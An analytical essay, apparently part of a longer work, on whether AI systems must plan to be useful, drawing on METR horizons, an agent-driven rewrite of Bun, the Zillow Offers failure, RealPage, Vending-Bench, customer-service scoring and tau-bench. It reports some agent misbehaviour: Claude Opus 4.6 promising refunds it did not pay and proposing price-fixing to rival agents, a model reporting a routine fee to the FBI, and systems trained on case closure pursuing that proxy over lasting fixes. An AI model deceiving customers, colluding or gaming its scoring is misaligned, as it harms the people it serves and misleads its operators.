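Comparing the two horizons helps show how a model fails. If failure were equally likely at every moment of a task, each extra hour would reduce the chance of success by the same factor, and the 80 per cent horizon would be about 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)).

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. If the model failed at a constant rate over the course of a task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about an hour and a half, a third of its 50 per cent horizon. It failed more short tasks than that, with 80 per cent success at 27 minutes where a constant rate implies 94 per cent. For long tasks the difference goes the other way. At about 19 hours, four times the 50 per cent horizon, a constant rate implies 6 per cent success,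 while a logistic curve through METR's two figures gives about 31 per cent.

So the difficulty of a task for the model depended on more than its length. Some half-hour tasks probably contained a step it couldn't do, while it completed some much longer ones without a fatal mistake. This could happen because the model repaired its mistakes, or because some tasks suited it better than others. We can't distinguish these explanations using the two horizons.

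Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives further evidence against a simple link between task length and difficulty. He reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement can also move a horizon a long way within that range, which is a reason not to read much into the exact figure of 27 minutes.

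The gap matters more to an employer than either figure. A model that finishes half of all five-hour tasks is useful if somebody can easily tell which half it finished. Without a good way to check, the employer can safely give it only much shorter tasks.

### Tests and workplaces

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on limitations that METR acknowledges: software scores every task automatically, no task involves other agents, few tasks require using a limited resource sparingly, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. The instalments project differs from these tasks in at least two of these ways, since the programmer had to consult the finance team and a wrong tax report would have cost customers money.

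Figures from real work are much lower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 per cent horizon on tasks inside AI companies at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular program may need as little as a tenth of the time. Naam allows for this and still finds a large gap.

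METR has since tried to cover more of this work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

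When a program can check the result of a task, developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on that task, and an agent can use the same kind of check to correct its own work. Both are harder when nobody can state precisely what would count as success.

### A large program in eleven days

One of the largest documented jobs by coding agents is the translation of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun's developers had written 535,496 lines of it in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and they kept finding crashes and memory leaks. Rust prevents many such faults automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator had Claude translate the whole program in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and had bought Bun, and he used a version of the model the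 company had not yet released.

Sumner made the main strategic decisions himself. He chose to translate everything at once rather than piece by piece, and to keep the new code as close to the old as possible. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the procedure on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

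The agents worked in loops. One copy of the model translated a file, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers were told to assume that the code was wrong, and they saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning, which makes a reviewer less likely to repeat the translator's misunderstanding. Further loops fixed the Rust compiler errors and then the failing tests. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once.

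The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. Several copies interfered with each other's work by using commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands in the procedure. For most of the 11 days he monitored the loops, read their output and had Claude adjust the procedure when something went wrong. He merged the new version himself once every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

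Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and guesses that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. He reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards. One came from a placeholder number that an agent had filled in, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. The test suite, with more than a million checks, had not caught this.

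Sumner is the only source for most of these details. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found that it contained Bun with a version number not yet publicly released. That supports Sumner's statement that the tool already used the Rust version, but not his account of how the work went.

The case is good evidence that agents can pursue a fixed outcome through thousands of corrections. It is weaker evidence about choosing what to build, because the old program already defined correct behaviour in nearly every situation. Its tests were written in a third language, so they also worked on the new version. The instalments project, by contrast, had no finished program to copy.

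### More code and more value

More code is worth paying for only if it does something useful, and two large studies help show how much of the extra code does.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise could have other causes, so the paper compares each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months. Its main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain from AI. The paper treats its results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its use.

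The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Older code may require more of the reading and tracing that the instalments project needed, but the newer collections also used more modern technology, which might also explain the difference.

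The quality of the code is harder to judge. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that only undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their data might not reveal damage that builds up more slowly. They acknowledge that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

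Demirer and colleagues come closer to measuring value by tracking projects, releases and app use as well as code. The 180 per cent rise in commits came with only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary of September 2026. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew reports increases of 741 per cent in lines of code, 65 per cent in pull requests and 20 per cent in releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

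They attribute this to bottlenecks in the work that people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one can't easily replace the other. In the standard economic formula, if both kinds of effort carry equal weight, tripling the AI's contribution raises output by about 24 per cent, and an unlimited contribution raises it by only 26 per cent. Review is one such bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes AI-assisted changes arriving faster than people can check them, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that open-source AI projects receive less human review as signs of automation increase.

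These results suggest that current agents don't do the whole of a programmer's job, but they aren't evidence against premise 2. Somebody still has to decide which feature is worth building, whether a change is safe to release and what to do when users ignore it, and these decisions also require weighing consequences. The flat figure for app use may simply reflect the limited time people have for apps.

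### How strong a "requires"

For a change like the instalments project, the evidence supports the middle reading of premise 2, that planning is required in practice at human level. The work involves faults that appear far from their causes and repairs that pass the tests but don't satisfy the customer. Blind retries become hopeless as the number of steps grows, and a fixed procedure fails at the first problem its author didn't foresee. The strongest reading fails because a table of suitable edits is still conceivable, even if it would be too large to build. Even the weakest reading is too strong for tasks like completing a line or renaming a function.

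The case for the middle reading comes mainly from the structure of the work, and much less from what researchers know about how coding agents work internally. METR's results and the Bun translation show goal-directed capability, because the systems reached specified outcomes despite obstacles. They don't show that the model predicted and compared the results of its actions, and Carlsmith's warning about inferring this from successful coding still applies.

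It's also unclear from the evidence how much of the planning the AI has to do itself. Sumner chose the strategy for Bun and redesigned the procedure when it failed, while the agents made thousands of smaller diagnoses, more than any single engineer could have made in 11 days. The most informative experiment would assign the same set of large changes to agents and to programmers who use only code completion, then compare the finished software and the hours of human work. Demirer and colleagues compare the two kinds of tool, but they count commits and releases across whatever projects the developers were working on.

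## Finding underpriced real estate

Checking and retrying help a lot on long coding jobs, where a programmer can rerun the tests minutes after a fix. Someone who buys a house to resell it may wait months to learn whether the price was right, and by then it is too late to retry because they have already spent the money.

A valuation model can give this buyer a house's likely sale price, based on facts such as floor area, location and past sales. Software can also do the rest of the work, which is to search for candidates, decide which ones justify the cost of an inspection, bid, negotiate, hold the house and resell it. A house with an estimated value $20,000 above its asking price is not worth buying at that price if repairs, fees and interest come to $25,000.

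The valuation model sells well as a tool. Zillow, an American property website, has published free estimates called Zestimates since 2006. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives their median error as 2.65 per cent for houses on the market, where the asking price is a strong clue, and 7.26 per cent for the rest. In 2021 Zillow made $545 million before tax from selling advertising and software around its estimates and listings, but lost $881 million from buying and reselling houses.

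### How a good estimate loses money

Suppose a company buys houses using a valuation model that is right on average. The model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000, so about two-thirds of its estimates fall within $20,000 of the true value. This level of accuracy is plausible, and it implies a median error of about $13,500, or 3.5 per cent of Zillow's average sale price of $387,600 in 2021.

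Sellers know what their houses are worth and will accept up to $15,000 less for a quick sale. The company offers its estimate minus a fixed discount and later resells the houses it buys at their true value. For simplicity, this example ignores repairs, fees and interest.

Call the true value V, the error in the estimate ε and the discount d. The offer is V + ε − d, and the seller accepts if that is at least V − 15,000. V cancels out, which leaves

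accept if ε ≥ d − 15,000

profit = V − (V + ε − d) = d − ε

If every seller accepted, the errors would average out to zero and the company would make d per house. But sellers accept only when the error is high enough, and the average error among those offers is

E[ε | ε ≥ c] = σ × φ(c/σ) / (1 − Φ(c/σ))

Here c is d − 15,000, σ is the standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

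With a $5,000 discount, c is −10,000 and c/σ is −0.5. The share of sellers who accept is 1 − Φ(−0.5), or 69 per cent. The average error on the houses they sell is 20,000 × 0.3521 / 0.6915, or about $10,200. The discount covers $5,000 of that, so the company loses about $5,200 per purchase.

With a $30,000 discount, c/σ is 0.75 and only 23 per cent of sellers accept. The average error on their houses is much larger, at 20,000 × 0.3011 / 0.2266, or about $26,600. But the discount is larger than this error, so the company gains about $3,400 per purchase.

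| Discount | Offers accepted | Average overestimate on houses bought | Result per purchase | Result per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 69% | $10,200 | −$5,200 | −$358,000 |
| $15,000 | 50% | $16,000 | −$1,000 | −$48,000 |
| $30,000 | 23% | $26,600 | +$3,400 | +$78,000 |
| $40,000 | 11% | $34,600 | +$5,400 | +$57,000 |

The sellers who accept the company's offers are disproportionately those whose houses it has overvalued. Economists call this adverse selection. A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most.

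Sellers can refuse low offers, which also limits the company's gains but not its losses. Nobody sells a $300,000 house for less than $285,000, so the company can make at most $15,000 on it. But if the model overestimates the house's value by $50,000 and the company offers $5,000 less than the estimate, it pays $345,000 and loses $45,000.

Better prediction helps. With a standard deviation of $10,000, the $5,000 discount would earn about $2,100 per purchase. But however accurate the model is, the company still has to choose a discount. The right choice depends on how sellers respond and on what the company wants, since the $40,000 discount earns more per house but less in total.

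### Who has to do the optimising

An analyst can calculate once that a discount of about $30,100 gives the highest total profit, then enter that number into the software, which only has to subtract it from each estimate. So the example shows that somebody must optimise, but not that the AI must plan. As long as the market stays the same, a fixed rule works as well as any other method.

Errors that affect every house at once are much more dangerous than errors on single houses. Over 10,000 purchases the single-house errors almost average out, so the company can predict their cost and build it into the discount, but a fall in the whole market doesn't average out. Suppose prices stop rising and every estimate is $15,000 too high. The $30,000 discount is then effectively $15,000. Acceptances rise from 23 to 50 per cent, so the company buys more houses just when it is overestimating their value,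 and its gain of $3,400 per purchase becomes a loss of about $1,000.

The analyst could review the discount every week, or a programmer could add a rule that raises it whenever acceptances go above 30 per cent, much as a thermostat responds to temperature. Such a rule is weak because acceptances can rise for different reasons. If a large local employer has closed, more owners may need to sell quickly and will accept a lower price. The company may do well to keep buying, though it may also find fewer people to resell to. Working out why acceptances rose takes some investigation, and the right response depends on what the company expects to happen next.

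The case for premise 2 is stronger where conditions change quickly and vary a lot between neighbourhoods, because a person can't review every neighbourhood in time. For a small investor in one town, a valuation tool and a spreadsheet may be enough.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow tried to run this business at scale through Zillow Offers, a service begun in 2018 that bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. According to the annual report, Zillow priced the houses using both in-person evaluations and proprietary algorithms. The assessment covered the expected time to resale, the cost of renovation, market conditions, the likely resale price, and the costs of closing and holding. The algorithms were therefore one part of a process that people designed and supervised.

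When Zillow announced the closure on its November 2021 earnings call, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company had wanted to be a market maker, a trader that earns a small margin on many quick resales and avoids betting on prices (Zillow, 2021). This required forecasting house prices three to six months ahead. Zillow aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each house, but its results went from a gain of 5.76 per cent in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth.

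The losses came just after a rapid expansion. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* show total inventory rising from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021. On 18 October the company stopped signing new contracts, citing limited capacity to renovate and process houses. On 2 November it decided to close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its write-downs for the year reached $407.9 million, which it attributed to "unintentionally purchasing homes at higher prices" than it now expected to sell them for.

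The Real Deal (2022), a property trade publication, reported that Zillow lost an average of about $25,000 per house sold, before interest, and that it sold the houses faster and at much smaller losses than it had expected.

Zillow blamed unpredictable prices, and said renovation delays made the problem worse by forcing it to hold houses for longer. Barton said the company could probably fix its forecasts in most markets, but he thought it couldn't fix the amount of capital it would have to risk to reach a profitable size. He also said that only about 10 per cent of serious sellers had accepted an offer, which left the rest disappointed. The calculation above suggests why such a low acceptance rate is hard to avoid, since a discount large enough to protect the buyer will put off most sellers.

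Others blame the company more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) noted that Zillow first blamed a labour shortage, when it had misread the market and overpaid. Fortune (2021) emphasised the business model, in which Zillow had to get the price right over a few months and pay the high costs of buying and selling, whereas most owners keep a house for years.

On the call, the chief financial officer said that managers chose to speed up buying after a good first quarter. At the time, prices were rising faster than the models had forecast, so houses resold for more than expected. Later in the year price growth slowed sharply, and Zillow found that it had agreed to pay too much.

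Shareholders sued Zillow on 16 November 2021, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. They allege that the company raised its models' prices to win more sellers. In the example, that would mean cutting the discount to buy more homes. Their law firm, Hagens Berman, reports that the court certified the class and then paused the case during an appeal.

These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell from Zillow's accounts how much each contributed. The failure is good evidence that a house-buying business needs more than a valuation model, but it gives little reason to think an AI planner would have done better. People already planned Zillow's purchases, and an AI using the same forecasts could have bought the same houses. It would have done better only if it had noticed the slowdown sooner or given more weight to the chance that the forecasts were wrong.

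### AI agents as buyers and sellers

Companies still buy houses in this way. Opendoor, the best known of them, appointed Kaz Nejatian as chief executive in September 2025, and he promised to rebuild it around software and AI. He planned to buy more houses and resell them faster, using AI for parts of the work such as assessing a house's condition. Faster resale reduces the risk that hurt Zillow, because the company doesn't have to predict prices as far ahead. Zillow kept to making tools, and in October 2025 it released an app inside ChatGPT that lets people search its listings in conversation.

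An agent could also work for an ordinary buyer or seller. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if AI agents searched, negotiated and made transactions for people. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the costs of using a market, such as those of finding prices and negotiating terms, explain much of how firms are organised. Agents could make many of these costs very low.

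Shahidi and colleagues expect real estate to be among the first markets to adopt agents. A house is a large purchase that takes effort to evaluate, and the typical buyer has little practice at it, while professionals do it every day. People already pay human agents for these reasons. An AI agent could also compare far more houses than a person has time for and keep watching the market for months at little extra cost.

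Their account supports premise 5 because it attributes demand to the result people want. They point out that nobody enjoys watching software compile a list of prices, so people will use an agent if it gets them a better deal or saves them effort.

Shahidi and colleagues also see complex preferences as an obstacle, so they expect agents to spread sooner where preferences are simple. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent only needs to learn the seller's tradeoff between the two. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the light and much else, and may not be able to list it all. An assistant might notice that a client keeps returning to houses near parks and ask about it, but small errors in a long list of preferences can add up to the wrong house. Shahidi and colleagues add that an agent has to learn when to act alone and when to ask.

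Most of this is prediction. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that the product does not yet exist in the form they describe, and they leave the engineering problems aside. They also warn that agents won't necessarily make markets work better, even if each person gains by using one.

### Rent recommendations

Software can move a market without making any transactions itself if enough people follow its advice. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the owners of apartment buildings. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued it under competition law. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, and that its software used the data to recommend prices to all of them. They also alleged that the software had features that accepted recommendations automatically, and that RealPage staff encouraged landlords to follow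 them. RealPage replied that its customers were free to reject the recommendations and often did.

Suppose two landlords own similar buildings on the same street. If one raises the rent by $50, tenants can move next door, so the increase may cost more than it brings in. If both follow the same advice and raise the rent together, the tenants have nowhere cheaper to go, even if the landlords never planned this or talked to each other.

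Calder-Wang and Kim tested for such an effect in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). They found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times than other buildings. Better pricing alone could explain this, but they also compared the rents with what each landlord would charge to maximise only its own profit, and concluded that coordination fitted the data better. They estimated the extra cost to tenants at about $25 per apartment per month. This estimate depends on their model of how tenants choose between buildings, so it is less secure than the finding about good and bad times.

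In November 2025 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data less than a year old to recommend rents. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

Although the software is a tool, a landlord who accepts every recommendation has handed the decision to the software, which then does the optimising. Having a person take the final step keeps the planning out of the machine only if that person considers the alternatives.

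### AI agents in charge of money

No public test has given an AI agent a large property budget, but several have given agents small businesses to run. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, the model only said it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes at a loss, and staff talked it into a series of discounts.

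The model could look up what the goods cost, so these failures didn't come from a hard prediction problem. It failed to use what it knew to make a profitable decision. A system that can value a property could likewise fail to decide profitably whether to buy it.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better tools largely stopped the losses. One of the most useful changes was a fixed rule, written by people, that made the agent check prices and delivery times before it gave a quote. The agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until somebody pointed out that American law bans onion futures.

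A real shop gives only one result at a time, so simulations are better for comparing models. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs introduced one in *Vending-Bench* (2025). The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Each task is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them sensibly over thousands of steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs. A person finished their only run with $844.

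Results varied widely between runs. A typical failure began when a model assumed an order had arrived, sent someone to stock the machine and found that the goods weren't there. Some models never recovered. In one run the model decided the business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so lack of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

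Later models have done better. Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025, with a simulated year of trading and some dishonest suppliers. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average balance of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000.

Opus 4.6 made some of its money by promising customers refunds that it didn't pay. In a version with several competing machines, it also proposed price-fixing to its rivals. Its operators hadn't suggested these profitable strategies, so it found them itself, as we would expect if the capability were goal-directed. However, its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it may have recognised that it was in a simulation, so we can't infer from this what it would do in a real shop.

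Trading shares is a harder test, because other skilled traders have usually removed the easy profits. Earlier studies had reported that language models could beat the market, but most had tested a few well-known shares over short periods. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Li, Kim and colleagues ran the strategies on historical data covering about two decades and more than 100 shares, and most of the advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose and took too much risk when it fell. The models are older than today's, and a test on past prices can make a model look better than it is if its training data included news of what happened next. Although that bias should have helped, the strategies still struggled to beat simply buying shares and keeping them, which needs no planning after the first day.

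## Optimising customer-service replies

A customer-service department gets feedback much sooner than a house buyer, often within minutes. A large company also has records of millions of conversations, so developers can train a system directly on the results of its replies. They first have to decide which result to count, and that decision largely determines what the system will work towards.

### Three ways to choose a reply

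Suppose a customer tells an internet provider that the connection keeps dropping. An imitator, trained on conversations in which good staff handled similar complaints, writes what they would probably have written. An immediate optimiser predicts each possible reply's immediate score, such as whether the customer will mark the problem as solved, and sends the reply with the best predicted score. A whole-conversation optimiser picks the reply that should lead to the best final result, even if that reply solves nothing by itself.

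If h is the conversation so far and r is a possible reply, the three rules are

imitation: send r with probability P(r | h)

immediate score: r* = argmaxᵣ E[s | h, r]

whole conversation: r* = argmaxᵣ E[S | h, r]

Here P(r | h) is the chance that good staff would send r at that point, s is the score right after the reply, S is the score once the case is over, and E is the expected value.

Only the whole-conversation optimiser plans across turns. To estimate S for a question such as "does this happen on every device?", it has to predict how the customer might answer and what it could do after each answer.

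An imitator can still ask good questions if the staff it copies ask them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, note that the best support workers ask more questions before offering a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. An imitator could pick up this habit without comparing consequences, just as the lookup table for noughts and crosses contains moves that somebody else worked out.

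Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models on whole conversations. *MUA-RL* (2025) does this for models that use software tools while talking to a customer, and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) does it to balance usefulness against cost over a dialogue. Even after such training, an observer may not be able to tell from the model's replies whether it is planning.

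### Cases that reopen

Say that Reply A tells the customer to restart the router. This closes 70 per cent of cases, because the connection usually comes back, but 30 per cent of those cases reopen when it drops again. Reply B first asks which devices lose the connection and then suggests a fix to match. It closes only 60 per cent of cases, since some customers never answer the question, but just 5 per cent of those reopen. The shares that stay solved are

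Reply A: 0.70 × (1 − 0.30) = 49%

Reply B: 0.60 × (1 − 0.05) = 57%

A system scored on immediate closure learns to send Reply A. Out of 1,000 customers, it closes 100 more cases than it would with Reply B, but 80 fewer customers get a lasting solution.

The company could subtract a penalty from the score whenever a case reopens. If a closed case earns one point, the average scores are as follows.

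| Penalty for a reopened case | Reply A | Reply B | Reply the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.600 | A |
| Half a point | 0.595 | 0.585 | A |
| One point | 0.490 | 0.570 | B |

The system switches to Reply B only when the penalty for a reopened case exceeds about 0.56 points. If the company sets the penalty at half a point, the system will still choose the reply about restarting the router, even if the company knows that reopened cases are bad.

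Other scores have similar problems. Reply A does better on a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat, because the customer's connection is working at that moment, but Reply B would probably do better on a survey a week later. A score based only on cost rewards short conversations, including those cut short by making the customer give up.

Training can therefore give a system a goal that nobody wrote into its instructions. A system trained on case closures would tend to send Reply A even if its only instruction were to "help the customer solve the problem". An observer could predict its replies better by assuming that it aims to close cases than by reading the instructions. The tendency would persist from one customer to the next, as a standing goal does, though it might be only a habit of replying.

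As with the house buyer's discount, the AI doesn't need to plan here, because a supervisor who saw the figures could add the question to a script. Planning is more useful when the right question depends on what the customer has already said and tried.

### Suggested replies for human staff

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a tool whose users did this planning themselves. Their data cover 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American business-software company. The chats averaged about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time diagnosing the problem. The tool suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. Only the workers saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore.

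The tool mainly imitated human workers, but its training data also included some information about results. Its developers trained GPT-3 further on past conversations labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to conversations by top performers.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and workers on the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare each worker's change in performance with that of workers who did not yet have the tool. Managers chose who got it first, so this was not a randomised experiment. A small pilot that assigned access at random gave similar results, although the data on its control group were missing.

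Access to the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent, from about two. Chats became almost four minutes shorter. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

Novices and weaker performers gained the most. Productivity rose by 36 per cent for the least skilled fifth, and workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain in productivity, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the tool's suggestions may have distracted these workers or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

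Like code completion, the tool was valuable even though a person made the decisions. The results also show the limits of imitation. Two broad topics (payroll and taxes, and account access) made up half of all chats, and 16 topics made up more than 90 per cent. The tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems, and it made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic. Staff followed only 38 per cent of its suggestions on average, so they still had to judge which ones suited the customer.

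This was an early system at a single company, and a current model could probably make better suggestions on more topics. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment at Alibaba, also finds drawbacks for top performers, whose workflow the AI disrupted. It finds that AI can improve customer interactions without improving the rate at which problems get solved, so a company that measured only the interactions would overestimate the benefit.

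### Agents that handle the request

Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, introduced a test for such agents in *τ-bench* (2024). A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent gets written company rules, along with tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flight reservations.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the rules allow only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to discover that it can do only one, work out both savings, and choose. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent told the customer both figures. The wording of the conversation can vary freely.

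The test also measures reliability, since a company can't let an agent try the same refund five times and keep the best attempt. Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. If it succeeded in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With six successes in eight trials, for example, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54 per cent.

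When the benchmark launched in 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61.2 per cent of the retail tasks and 35.2 per cent of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight trials, was just under 25 per cent. That figure would have been 61 per cent if GPT-4o had solved the same tasks every time, and about 2 per cent if it had had an independent 61 per cent chance of solving each task in each trial. GPT-4o was therefore reliable on some kinds of request but inconsistent on others.

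Some of its failures came from not looking ahead. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange two items, and the rules allowed only one exchange per order, so the agent had to include both items in a single exchange. It exchanged one straight away and could not exchange the other. A planner could have avoided this, but so could a system that followed the written rule. When Yao and colleagues removed the rules from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's score fell by only 4.4 percentage points in the retail tasks, where common sense usually gives the right answer, but by 22.4 points in the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and cancellations are more arbitrary.

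Models have since come close to the maximum on some of these tests. A second version, from June 2025, added tasks in which the agent has to guide customers through steps on their own phones. LLM Stats, which publishes third-party score tables, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 per cent on those tasks in *Tau2 Telecom* and at 91.9 per cent in retail. Spoken conversations are harder, but Sierra reports that the best voice agent's score rose from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 67 per cent in April 2026, compared with about 85 per cent for the best models working in text.

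The newest banking tasks leave much more room for improvement. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent 698 documents about a fictional bank's products and procedures. Some tools appear only in these documents, so the agent has to find out what it can do. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules and the card's recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. The simulated customer can also change the situation partway through, for example by finding a missing card in a jacket pocket after the agent has frozen it.

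The best score at launch in March 2026 was 25.5 per cent, and no model passed all four trials on more than 13.4 per cent of tasks. Even when given the right documents at the start, the best model reached only 39.7 per cent, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. Shi and colleagues observed that some models settled on an early guess about an unclear request instead of asking the customer, the same mistake as sending Reply A. The best score has since doubled to 51.3 per cent, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max, according to *All evaluations*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are less than a point behind.

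These scores have some weaknesses. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that the original still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have more than one valid result, and that its method of combining scores overestimates some models. Language models are also imperfect stand-ins for customers, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found differences between their behaviour and real people's on 165 of the tasks. Yao and colleagues also point out that an agent can earn full marks even if it makes a correct refund without the customer's permission.

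For routine requests, premise 2 holds only on its weakest reading. Planning may help, but a script or a good imitator can often handle these requests. The middle reading, that planning is required in practice, is more plausible for requests like the lost wallet, where the right action depends on facts the customer hasn't mentioned and the agent has to look for. A support worker with a suggestion tool can do that planning too, but the company then has to pay a person for every conversation.

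### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has tried to avoid that expense. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month. The trade publication CX Dive reported that these made up two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats and took under two minutes to resolve on average. Klarna also claimed that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company had stopped hiring by December.

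In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality", according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely in flexible shifts, so that customers could always reach a human. Many news reports described this as the failure of the AI project, but Siemiatkowski replied that they were wrong and that Klarna was giving its AI more customer-service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. The new staff were partly meant to replace a few thousand outsourced workers.

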